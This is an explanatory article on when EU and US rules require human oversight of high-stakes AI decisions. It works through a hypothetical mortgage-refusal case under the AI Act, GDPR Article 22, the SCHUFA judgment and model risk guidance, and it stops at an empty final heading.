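# Human oversight of high-stakes AI decisions: when it must happen and how to prove it

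## What counts as a decision, and the two kinds of rules that govern it

Human oversight of AI decisions means that a competent person with the authority to act can understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. It matters most for high-stakes decisions, which have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as decisions on credit, work, health care, benefits or liberty. The European Union has made such oversight a legal duty for some AI systems. Bank supervisors have a different concern and ask lenders to check the statistical models they rely on. Both sets of rules can apply when a large lender refuses a loan.

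### The loan case

A woman applies online for a mortgage from an imaginary bank. An AI system uses her income and her record of paying bills to estimate how likely she is to repay. If the estimate falls below a cut-off chosen by the bank's credit committee, the system shows a loan officer a proposed refusal. The officer accepts the proposal or decides differently, and the bank writes to the applicant.

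The software company that built the system and sold it to the bank is the provider. The bank, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both the provider and the deployer. The score and the proposed refusal are the system's output. If the officer grants the loan anyway, that is an override.

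He may also accept proposals without enough checking because they usually look right or because two hundred more are waiting. This is automation bias, which EU law describes in *Article 14* (European Commission) as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The system keeps a log, an automatic record of events such as when it produced the score. This log may not show what the officer looked at or why he agreed, so the bank also needs an oversight record, which combines log entries and human entries to show what a reviewer saw, decided and did in one case.

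### When a refusal takes effect

The officer can prevent a wrong refusal only until it takes effect, which is the moment of commitment. After that, the bank can only correct it. Commitment is hard to pinpoint in practice, although a process diagram shows it as a single point somewhere between the officer's click and the letter.

In law, a decision can come before anyone commits to an outcome. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies credit scores to banks, which refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was low. The EU's highest court held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that producing such a score can itself be a decision. A bank employee could in principle still have granted the loan, but that possibility matters little when the score nearly always determines the outcome.

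The same thing can happen entirely inside the bank. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes workflows that present an output as a recommendation but treat it internally as the default decision. It adds that a reviewer who disagrees may have to give a longer justification than one who agrees, though it gives no figures on how common this is. In the loan case, if the reviewer can accept the recommendation with one click but must write a memo to override it, much of the decision was made months earlier, when the credit committee chose the cut-off.

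Release times also make it less clear when a refusal takes effect. Suppose the system refuses an application at four in the afternoon and the bank sends the letter at six the next morning. The bank's database shows the application as refused all evening, but nobody outside the bank knows, and an officer who opens the file at nine that evening can still prevent the refusal. If the bank instead displays the refusal as soon as the applicant submits her form, an officer who looks thirty seconds later can only correct it.

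Reversing a decision does not always undo its effects. A bank can easily withdraw a refusal letter and offer the loan, but if the applicant wanted the money for a particular house and the seller has meanwhile signed with someone else, she still loses the house. The bank's systems record the letter but not the seller's deadline. A slow review can do the same damage without any refusal, since she may also lose the house while her application waits three weeks in a queue. A designer therefore needs to know both when a decision takes effect and how much of that effect anyone can later undo.

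### Four arrangements

The bank can put a person at four places on this timeline. Under prior approval, nothing takes effect until that person agrees. Under a veto period, the refusal takes effect after a set time, say 24 hours, unless the person stops it. The other two places are reviews after commitment. In a review of single cases, chosen by sample or at the applicant's request, the officer can correct an individual refusal. In a periodic review of the whole system, staff look at many decisions together and may find, for example, that the system underrates self-employed applicants. Changing the system then helps the next self-employed applicant, but it doesn't help one refused last month unless the bank also reopens her case.

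| Arrangement | When the person acts | If nobody acts | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before commitment | The application waits | This refusal, by preventing it |
| Veto period | Before commitment, within a set time | The refusal takes effect when the time runs out | This refusal, by preventing it |
| Later review of single cases | After commitment | The refusal stands | This refusal, by correcting it |
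| Periodic review of the whole system | After many commitments, for example every quarter | The system runs on unchanged | Future decisions |

Prior approval and a veto period work much the same when the officer reads every file. When the officer is ill or overloaded, prior approval delays decisions, while a veto period lets errors through.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build a general account on this difference. Engineers and lawyers usually speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but Baum and Laux think this spatial metaphor obscures more than it clarifies. They instead define the two positions by the person's causal role in the decision. A human is in the loop if the process can never effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but the person can intervene to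 prevent, modify or override it. They compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) treat this as a matter of degree in their widely used scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those two levels. One can apply their definitions by supposing that the loan officer goes on leave and nobody replaces him. He was a gate if refusals stop, and at most a switch if they continue. A mandatory sign-off is a gate even if he never reads the file.

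The answer also depends on which process is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route. Likewise, the loan officer might be a gate for refusals and a switch for approvals, and have no part in the scoring.

Their test for timing is whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, no matter how much time has passed. The officer who reviews the afternoon's refusals at nine in the evening still acts on those decisions, because the letters go out at six the next morning. A colleague who reads the same list at seven can, in their scheme, only influence later decisions. They also allow for people who set limits before the system runs, as the credit committee did with its cut-off, provided those people can revise the limits in light of the results.

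Two details of the scheme fit the loan case less well. Baum and Laux count decisions "released only after batch review" as a case of correction, but if the release really waits for the reviewer, their own definition makes that person a gate. The test is whether the bank's server releases the decisions at six o'clock even if nobody has reviewed them. Their account of delayed review covers changes to the system's future behaviour but doesn't separately cover reopening a single refusal after the letter has gone. Lenders can often reopen a refusal, which is a reason to keep the two forms of later review apart.

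Baum and Laux stress that being a gate does not make a person effective. They use "human overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. They argue that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a gate who approves everything, but the argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment comparing the two. They also hold that oversight is always corrective. This fits poorly with the EU AI Act, whose article on human oversight, Article 14, also requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

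### Who writes the rules, and for whom

Two kinds of rules apply to the bank. AI-specific regulation and the laws on automated decisions protect the applicant, while model risk guidance is mainly meant to protect the bank from its own models.

AI-specific regulation is binding law for AI systems as such. The main example is the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 and which binds providers and deployers. It regulates each AI system according to its intended purpose, and its main duties attach to high-risk systems, meaning those in certain listed categories. One category, reproduced in *Annex I* by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. A system can belong to this category even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's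 *Essential Services* lists as an example a score that merely supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, but excludes a system that only values the house. A bank that deploys a credit-scoring system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). These duties apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, a date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

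Laws on automated decisions apply to individual decisions about individual people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, binds controllers, the organisations that determine why and how to process personal data, and already applies to the bank. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. To determine whether a decision was "solely" automated, lawyers test for meaningful human involvement, which means that a person really took part in the decision rather than only endorsing the machine's output. According to DLA Piper, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has consistently looked for someone with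 the authority and competence to change the outcome.

Bank supervisors issue model risk guidance to address the losses that wrong or misused quantitative models can cause. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issue it jointly. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced their 2011 guidance, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers models, which the agencies define as complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The bank's scoring system fits that definition if it is a conventional statistical or machine-learning model. A rule that only compares the score with a cut-off probably does not, because the agencies exclude deterministic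 rules with no such theory behind them. They also exclude generative AI, so the guidance would not cover a language model that drafts the refusal letter.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is not strictly binding. It tells banks that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies may still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. It gives the main role to the experts who validate the model, generally before the bank first uses it, and who monitor its performance afterwards, rather than to the loan officer reviewing one applicant's file, who is a user of the model's output.

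The choice of unit matters to the applicant. Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 people in a year and 40 of them would have repaid. A validator may reasonably consider a 2% share of mistaken refusals good performance and approve the model for another year. But each of those 40 people was wrongly refused, and a law that applies to single decisions gives each of them a claim, however well the model performs on average.

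Anyone designing or assessing this bank's oversight faces three questions. Must a person act before the refusal takes effect, or is it enough that someone can stop it or review it afterwards? What must the bank record so that an outsider can later establish who reviewed which case, and when? How do the rules that protect the applicant differ from the guidance on models, when the same scoring system and files may have to satisfy both?

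## When the EU AI Act requires a human to act

In the loan case, the EU AI Act requires that people with the right skills and authority can understand the scoring system, override its output and stop it. It does not require the bank to have a person approve each refusal before it takes effect. The Act sets a specific time for human action in only a few situations, most of which involve biometric identification (recognizing people by their faces or other bodily features).

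### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14(1), in the version that the European Commission publishes, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use", including through suitable interfaces. That period is the months or years in which the bank runs the system. The paragraph does not require a person to act at a particular step in each decision, but oversight must be effective. A screen that shows the loan officer only the word "refuse" may well fall short, even if he opens every file.

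Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from the system's intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as the bank's personnel department using mortgage scores to screen job applicants. Oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

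Under paragraph 3, the measures must fit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a refusal screen that will not close until the officer enters a reason. It can also describe a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly meeting about unusual refusals, and either kind may be enough on its own.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do:

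- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. The loan officer should know, for example, if the developers had data on only a few self-employed applicants.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 620 means little to someone who does not know where the cut-off lies.
- Decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
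- Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a lender, a halt is probably safe only if it also holds back the refusal letters already queued for the next morning.

The provider must supply the system in a way that enables people to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph does not require anyone to look at a particular refusal. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, also reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override, but not that a human be present. This is the view of one practitioner, who runs a compliance advisory firm, and most of the paper is an economic model of contract penalties.

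Bauer also points out that a regulator cannot easily see whether the overseer has this ability. It can see that the bank assigned and trained someone, but that is weak evidence that he would catch a mistake. In a trial by Wang and colleagues that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. They made these errors even though they were making the diagnoses themselves.

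### Whether a power to disregard implies time to use it

A lawyer for the refused applicant could read paragraph 4 more strictly. If the officer must be able to disregard an output in any particular situation, he would seem to need a chance to act on every refusal before it takes effect, because he cannot disregard a refusal that has already reached the applicant. Some of the Act's wording supports this reading, but more of it supports the less strict one.

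| Wording | Where | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can decide "in any particular situation" to disregard an output | Article 14(4)(d) | A chance to act before each decision takes effect |
| Oversight aims to "prevent or minimise" risks | Article 14(2) | The same, though "minimise" leaves room for later correction |
| The overseer can "reverse" an output | Article 14(4)(d) | Correction afterwards can count as oversight |
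| Measures fit the system's "level of autonomy" | Article 14(3) | Some high-risk systems may act with little human input |
| People must learn of systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them | Article 26(11) | Some high-risk systems decide by themselves |
| Two people must confirm certain identifications "in addition" | Article 14(5) | Confirmation before acting is a special rule |

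The options the officer must have depend on how the word "or" in Article 14(4)(d) is read. It could mean that he must have every option on the list, just as a hotel that offers a guest tea or coffee must have both. On that reading, a bank that only lets him reverse refusals after the letters have gone out does not meet the requirement. If one option is enough, reversal will do. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" favour the second reading, because they allow the options to vary from one system to another.

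The biometric rule in Article 14(5) is harder to reconcile with the strict reading. If every high-risk system already needed a check before anyone acted on its output, the rule would only have to add a second checker. Instead, it sets out in full a ban on acting before confirmation and presents that ban as an additional requirement. The applicant's lawyer could reply that only the second person is additional, but then the legislature would not have needed to write out the whole ban.

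Even if a court accepted the strict reading, a human would not have to approve each decision in advance. A veto period would be enough, because it gives a human the chance to disregard a refusal. For example, a bank could hold refusals overnight and have an officer on duty who can stop any of them. This would meet the requirement even if the officer let most refusals through unread, provided he had the information and time to find the doubtful ones.

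Article 14 is better read as setting no general moment for human action, though timing still affects whether oversight is effective and proportionate to the risk. Review after the event may be enough for a credit card limit, which the bank can raise the next day. Such a review is much harder to defend for a dose of medicine, or for a mortgage applicant who will lose the house if the seller signs with someone else. Reversing the decision later would do little good in these cases, so the duty of effective oversight probably requires a chance to step in beforehand. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, and it is unlikely to do so before the duties apply.

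### Biometric identification, where the Act sets the timing

Article 14(5) requires prior human approval of matches from remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance and without their active involvement, for example by comparing their faces with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts or makes a decision based on it.

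Where other law allows it, a stadium operator might compare faces at the entrance with a list of banned fans. Two people must each confirm that the man at the entrance is the man on the list before a steward turns him away. The Act requires them to do this "separately", which suggests that the second person may not simply countersign the first one's conclusion, although the Act gives no method for keeping the two checks apart. The two people confirm only the man's identity, and one person can then decide whether to turn him away.

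The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself on the grounds that a second check takes too long. Still, the exception covers areas where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

Article 26(10) sets a different rule for police who use AI to identify people in recorded material, such as camera footage from the night of a robbery, which the Act calls post-remote biometric identification. To use it in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of an offence, the police must request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must ask in advance, or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". They don't need authorisation when they first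 try to put a name to a possible suspect, provided they rely on objective facts that others can check and that have a direct link to the crime.

The article requires the police only to request authorisation within 48 hours, and it sets no deadline for the answer. The European Commission writes in its summary of the article, which it labels as not legally binding, that they must "obtain" authorisation in that time. Suppose detectives run the footage at ten on Sunday morning. If the 48 hours run from that first use, which the article does not state, the request is due by ten on Tuesday morning. If the judge refuses on Thursday, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. By then they may have followed the lead for four days, and the paragraph does not state what happens to an arrest made in the meantime.

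The judge authorises the search but does not check the match. A match from recorded footage also comes from remote biometric identification, so the two-person rule applies unless a law has lifted it. Even then, the police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Article 26(10) also forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person, and member states may adopt stricter laws. Article 5 sets separate authorisation rules for live facial recognition by police in public places.

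### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Before selling a system, the provider must decide which oversight measures the system needs. The deployer must assign people to carry out the oversight, and Article 26(2) requires them to have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". An officer who is allowed to override any refusal but has an hour to review two hundred files arguably lacks that support.

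Companies tend to underestimate this duty, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The article finds that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who holds a post, but not whether that person has been trained on the system or told they may depart from its output.

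Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, but Article 26(1) requires them to use the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions require a loan officer to confirm each refusal, a bank using the system must arrange for that. Prior approval can thus become a legal duty for a particular bank even though Article 14 does not impose it in general. Process designers should therefore read the instructions for use before choosing between prior approval, a veto period and later review.

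Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates and to act on the system as a whole. If the deployer has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the officer notices that the system has started to refuse nearly everyone who recently moved house, overriding those refusals one at a time would not be enough, because the bank may have to stop using the system.

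Financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. This provision mentions only monitoring, but the duty to suspend the system is in the same subparagraph, so it is unclear whether complying with the governance rules meets that duty too. A cautious bank would assume that it does not and would name someone with the power to suspend the system.

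### Why adding a person does not change the category

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot avoid all these duties by adding a human reviewer. A reviewer does not change a system's intended purpose, so adding one does not affect whether the system falls within Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

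Article 6(3) provides a narrow exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. The provider must show that the system meets one of four conditions. Human involvement can help show that the system only performs a narrow procedural task, only prepares for an assessment, or only improves work that a person has already finished. A program that sorts incoming loan applications by date might qualify. The provider cannot get the exemption just by requiring someone to sign off.

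The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people, which in EU law means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Credit scoring of individuals is profiling, so the bank's system would remain high-risk even if its officers reconsidered every file from scratch.

Providers also cannot gain an exemption just by splitting a system up. The Commission's draft treats several AI components as one system when their combined output materially influences an individual decision. Suppose one module reads payslips, a second estimates the risk and a third drafts the recommendation. The provider cannot exempt the payslip reader as preparation if its output feeds the risk estimate. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked steps towards a high-risk purpose. A component can still qualify for exemption if it is genuinely separable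 and does not shape the assessment of the individual case.

The European Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's article *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission had planned to issue its guidance by 2 February, accepted comments until 23 June, and has no formal timetable for adopting a final text. Anyone who relies on the draft should check whether the Commission has replaced it. Even a final version would not bind the courts, but it would indicate how the authorities are likely to approach a case.

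The draft deals only with classification. It does not explain what effective oversight looks like, when a person must be able to step in, or how much training is enough. The European Commission wrote in the draft's introduction that separate guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers would follow. The European Union has since amended the Act to require Commission guidance on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include human oversight and the deployer's duties. It set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product law, but none for the guidance on these articles.

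### When the duties begin

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to begin on 2 August. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and remote biometric identification. For AI in products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body under EU product law, such as many medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The legislature explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have raised the cost of compliance. The regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

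Nobody can yet enforce these duties, and a bank with no oversight of its scoring system in late 2026 does not breach Article 14 or 26, though it may already be breaching the GDPR.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that installs its scoring system in 2026 and never changes the design could therefore still use it in 2031 without meeting Article 14. Some older systems must comply even without such changes. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, and the European Commission gives a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems listed in Annex X.

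The "grace period" exception can also cover copies of a system sold after 2 December 2027. The preamble to the amending regulation ties the exception to the system's type and model, so a software company that lawfully sells one copy before that date can go on selling the same unchanged design afterwards, and the buyers benefit too. A bank that buys its first copy in 2029 might then escape the duties. How long this lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Credit models usually need periodic retraining on new data, and the regulation does not state whether this changes a model's design. A bank that plans to rely on the exception should get the provider's view in writing, along with the date on which the first copy was sold.

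### What the Spanish supervisor recommends

While the Commission's guidance on oversight is pending, AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives a more definite answer on timing. It developed its guide to human oversight in a pilot scheme with companies and prospective regulators. The current revision, dated 10 December 2025, is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once the EU adopted the amending regulation.

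AESIA distinguishes three roles. A human in command is ultimately responsible for the system and its critical decisions, and there must always be one. A human in the loop validates each action before it happens. A human on the loop can reverse actions that the system has taken by itself. For high-risk systems, the agency usually recommends validating each action, even when there are many. It advises against relying on reversal, because the damage to people's fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

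The guide gives two invented examples. In one, a system assesses families' applications for public aid and proposes an amount, and an official validates each proposal against the family's economic and social circumstances. In the other, a system proposes insulin doses, and a doctor confirms or adjusts each dose before the patient fills the pump. The aid example resembles the loan case, since an aid decision can usually wait a few days and a mistake can leave a family without money. The insulin example shows the limits of the recommendation, since a doctor could not confirm every dose if the pump adjusted it every few minutes. AESIA concedes that people often cannot intervene in every action when volumes are high.

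This advice goes further than the text of Article 14, and AESIA does not present it as an interpretation of the article. AESIA lets the deployer choose the level of oversight, and the provider supplies the technical means for it. The deployer would not have this choice if the article required prior approval. However, the agency holds that a person must be present somewhere in the process, which is stricter than Bauer's reading. It also expects more testing and governance where people can exercise less control.

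Whichever level the deployer chooses, AESIA asks for a mechanism that can switch the system off immediately and a plan for keeping the service running afterwards. It also asks that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took.

A veto period does not fit neatly into this scheme. AESIA's human on the loop intervenes only after the action, whereas Baum and Laux use the phrase for anyone who can stop a default outcome, including before it takes effect. If a bank holds refusals for 24 hours so that an officer can stop them, no one has validated each refusal, but the officer can stop one before it has to be undone. AESIA's objection that the harm may be hard to reverse is much weaker while the letter is unsent, but it applies fully if the officer is ill and the letters go out anyway. A bank that wants to follow AESIA's advice with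 a veto period should therefore at least make the system hold refusals whenever no one is on duty to review them.

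## When laws on automated decisions require a human to act

Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions, has applied to the bank since May 2018, whereas the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The bank can comply with Article 22 in two ways. It can involve a person before the decision takes effect, so that the decision is no longer solely automated, or it can let the machine decide under one of three exceptions and, in most cases, offer human intervention to anyone who asks for it.

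### Two routes through Article 22

On the first route, the loan officer considers each proposed refusal and has real power to change it. Article 22 then does not apply to the refusal, so it does not require the bank to offer a second human review. The rest of the GDPR still applies.

The second route is open only if an exception applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller.
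- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the decision is based on sensitive data, such as health records, the bank also needs either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital is therefore much more restricted than a mortgage lender in letting a system decide alone.

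Article 22 of the GDPR sets no deadline for the human intervention. Article 12 gives the bank one month to tell the applicant what it has done about her request, and two more months if requests are complex or numerous. Suppose the system refuses a mortgage on 1 March and the applicant objects on 3 March. The bank can answer on 2 April and still meet the deadline. If the seller wanted an answer by 15 March, the applicant will have lost the house by then.

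The person who intervenes must also hear the applicant's explanation, for example that a bank error caused a missed payment, and be able to act on it. Running the same data through the same model again will produce the same refusal, so it is not really an intervention.

If no exception applies, a bank cannot make its automated refusals lawful by offering to review them. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. The bank would breach it with each automated refusal, even if the applicant never challenges the decision.

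Article 22 also covers favourable decisions. A loan approval creates a contract and so has legal effects. Having officers review only the system's refusals is a sensible use of their time, but the approvals are then solely automated decisions and need an exception. Few approved applicants are likely to complain, though some may object to the interest rate.

### Why a veto period may fall short

Article 22 is stricter on timing than Article 14 of the AI Act. A bank can probably satisfy Article 14 with a well-staffed veto period. Baum and Laux write that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, which is the gate in Baum and Laux's scheme. Baum and Laux regard Article 14 oversight as a structurally different form of involvement.

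Suppose the bank holds 50 refusals overnight. The officer on duty opens 12 of them, stops 2 and lets the other 10 go. The next morning the server sends the remaining 48 letters. The 38 refusals he never opened are solely automated, even though he could have opened any of them, because no person took part in them. The bank needs an exception for those 38.

The 10 refusals that he read and left alone are harder to classify. On Baum and Laux's account, his decision not to intervene made no causal difference to those letters, because they would have gone out anyway. They add that such vigilance still has value because he would have stopped a faulty refusal. A court might accept that he took part in these decisions, because Article 22 concerns what a decision is based on and he did weigh each file. But an outsider can't tell a refusal he read from one he skipped. The bank can avoid this dispute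 by requiring him to release each letter, which turns the veto period into prior approval.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

Requiring an officer to release letters is not enough either, because he can release them unread, and data protection authorities look at what he contributes. The European Data Protection Board expects reviewers to have authority and competence. DLA Piper adds independence, time and information, and warns that without them review can become "an evidentiary label rather than a meaningful safeguard".

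Each of these conditions gives a designer something to check in the loan case:

- **Authority.** The officer can grant a loan that the system proposes to refuse. If he must first persuade a manager who nearly always sides with the score, the manager is the person whose involvement counts.
- **Competence.** He knows enough about lending and about the system to recognise a doubtful case, such as an applicant whose income dipped during parental leave.
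- **Information.** He sees the payslips and the payment history as well as the score. An officer who sees only a score of 580 and a cut-off of 600 has nothing on which to base a different view.
- **Time.** An hour for two hundred files leaves 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the attachments.
- **Independence.** His pay and his appraisal do not depend on how often he agrees with the system.

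The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a checklist on human intervention that covers similar points. DLA Piper reports that it includes whether operators are trained and can override, suspend or disregard an output, and whether the organisation has procedures for escalating doubtful cases and hearing appeals. The checklist is for EU institutions, whose own data protection regulation has rules that correspond to Article 22. It does not bind a private bank, but it is a good indication of what a supervisor would want to see.

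These conditions mostly describe the reviewer's role, while Article 22 applies to each decision. An officer may have every power and skill on the list and still confirm thirty refusals without opening the files. Those thirty applicants have a good argument that a machine alone refused them, however well the bank designed the role. A supervisor will find it easier to examine the bank's procedures than what happened in one file, which is one reason the records matter so much.

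DLA Piper also advises organisations to list where a system only advises, where it effectively determines the result, and where the screen design or internal process makes people follow it by default. The last group is easy to overlook because the organisation chart shows a human decision-maker. It includes systems that let staff accept a recommended refusal with one click but require a memo to override it.

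### When the score is already the decision

Even a capable officer may review a case too late, after a score has already determined the outcome. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to an applicant after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse declined to order further disclosure, and the applicant went to court.

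The Court of Justice held that producing the score meets every condition of Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court rejected SCHUFA's defence that it only prepared decisions, which its customers then made.

Its main reason was that applicants would otherwise generally be left without the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would owe the explanation and the scoring company would not. The lender generally could not give it, because it does not know how the scoring company calculated the score.

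The Court did not set a threshold for "draws strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that receives 1,000 low scores and refuses 990 of those applications is close to the facts of the case. If it refuses 600, and its officers can point to what distinguished the other 400, the score looks more like one factor among several. Refusal rates alone do not prove that the score caused the refusals, because officers who studied only the payslips might also have refused 990. The lender would need some way to show that the score was not the cause.

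The judgment concerned a score from a separate company, and it may not reach as far when a bank builds its own system. The bank could argue that the gap does not arise because the applicant can put her questions to the organisation that made the score. That argument is a weak basis for designing a process, because the Court gave "decision" a broad meaning that does not depend on who calculates the score, and a bank's officer can follow a cut-off just as closely when the score is made in-house.

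The judgment also complicates the second route, because if the score is the decision, the scoring company needs its own exception and may have to offer human intervention. It may be able to rely on the contract exception, since the GDPR refers to a contract with "a data controller" and the lender is one, but this reading is open to dispute. An employee of the scoring company can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan, so an applicant with a poor score does best to contact both companies.

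A bank could reduce the risk by having the officer read the file and note a provisional view before he sees the score. If he then refuses, the refusal has a basis other than the score. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgment independently of a machine from people who form it through the machine. In their example of independent work, an AI system flags likely abnormalities on a mammogram, while a radiologist considers the image and the patient's history before recommending tests. They note that a person's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. They do not present it as a test under Article 22, but it fits the concern in SCHUFA.

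This takes time, and it makes little sense for a small overdraft. To save time, the bank could do it only for applications near the cut-off, where the officer's view is most likely to matter. Applicants far below the cut-off would then get less protection, though some may be there only because of a data error. For these applicants, the bank might do better to rely openly on an exception and make it easy to ask for a person.

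### What the pending EU amendments would change

The EU is considering an amendment that would make the contract exception easier to use. The European Commission unveiled the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, in November 2025 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Commission's version of the preamble described solely automated decisions as allowed under specific conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

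The wording affects doubtful cases, even if the exceptions are the same. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. If the article instead permitted automated decisions under certain conditions, a bank could argue for reading the permission more broadly, and it would be less clear that the rule protects people who never invoke it.

Member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have resisted this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to have dropped it. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

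The Council also kept the part of the proposal on when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading of the present law, a bank that employs loan officers can hardly claim that automation is necessary, because the officers could decide instead. Under the preamble to a June draft by the Council of the EU (2026), however, the bank could automate the decision even if a human could also take it. The draft adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. This rule compares only automated solutions, so a human decision would not count as the less intrusive alternative.

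If the EU adopts this wording, more lenders could have a person review a refusal only when the applicant asks, instead of before it is issued. The amendment would still leave "necessary" undefined. An online lender that promises an answer within a minute could make a good case that it needs full automation. A bank that takes three weeks to decide on a mortgage would find it harder to explain why an officer could not review the application in that time. The wording is also in the preamble, which guides courts in reading the law but cannot override the article.

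None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the main GDPR changes in that position and lists none to Article 22. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report from two committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament and the Council can start negotiating only when Parliament has adopted its own position. It had not yet done so, according to a bulletin of 24 November 2026 from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. A bank designing its process now should therefore work from the existing Article 22 and take legal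 advice before relying on the contract exception for decisions that its staff could make.

### Laws that name the person who decides

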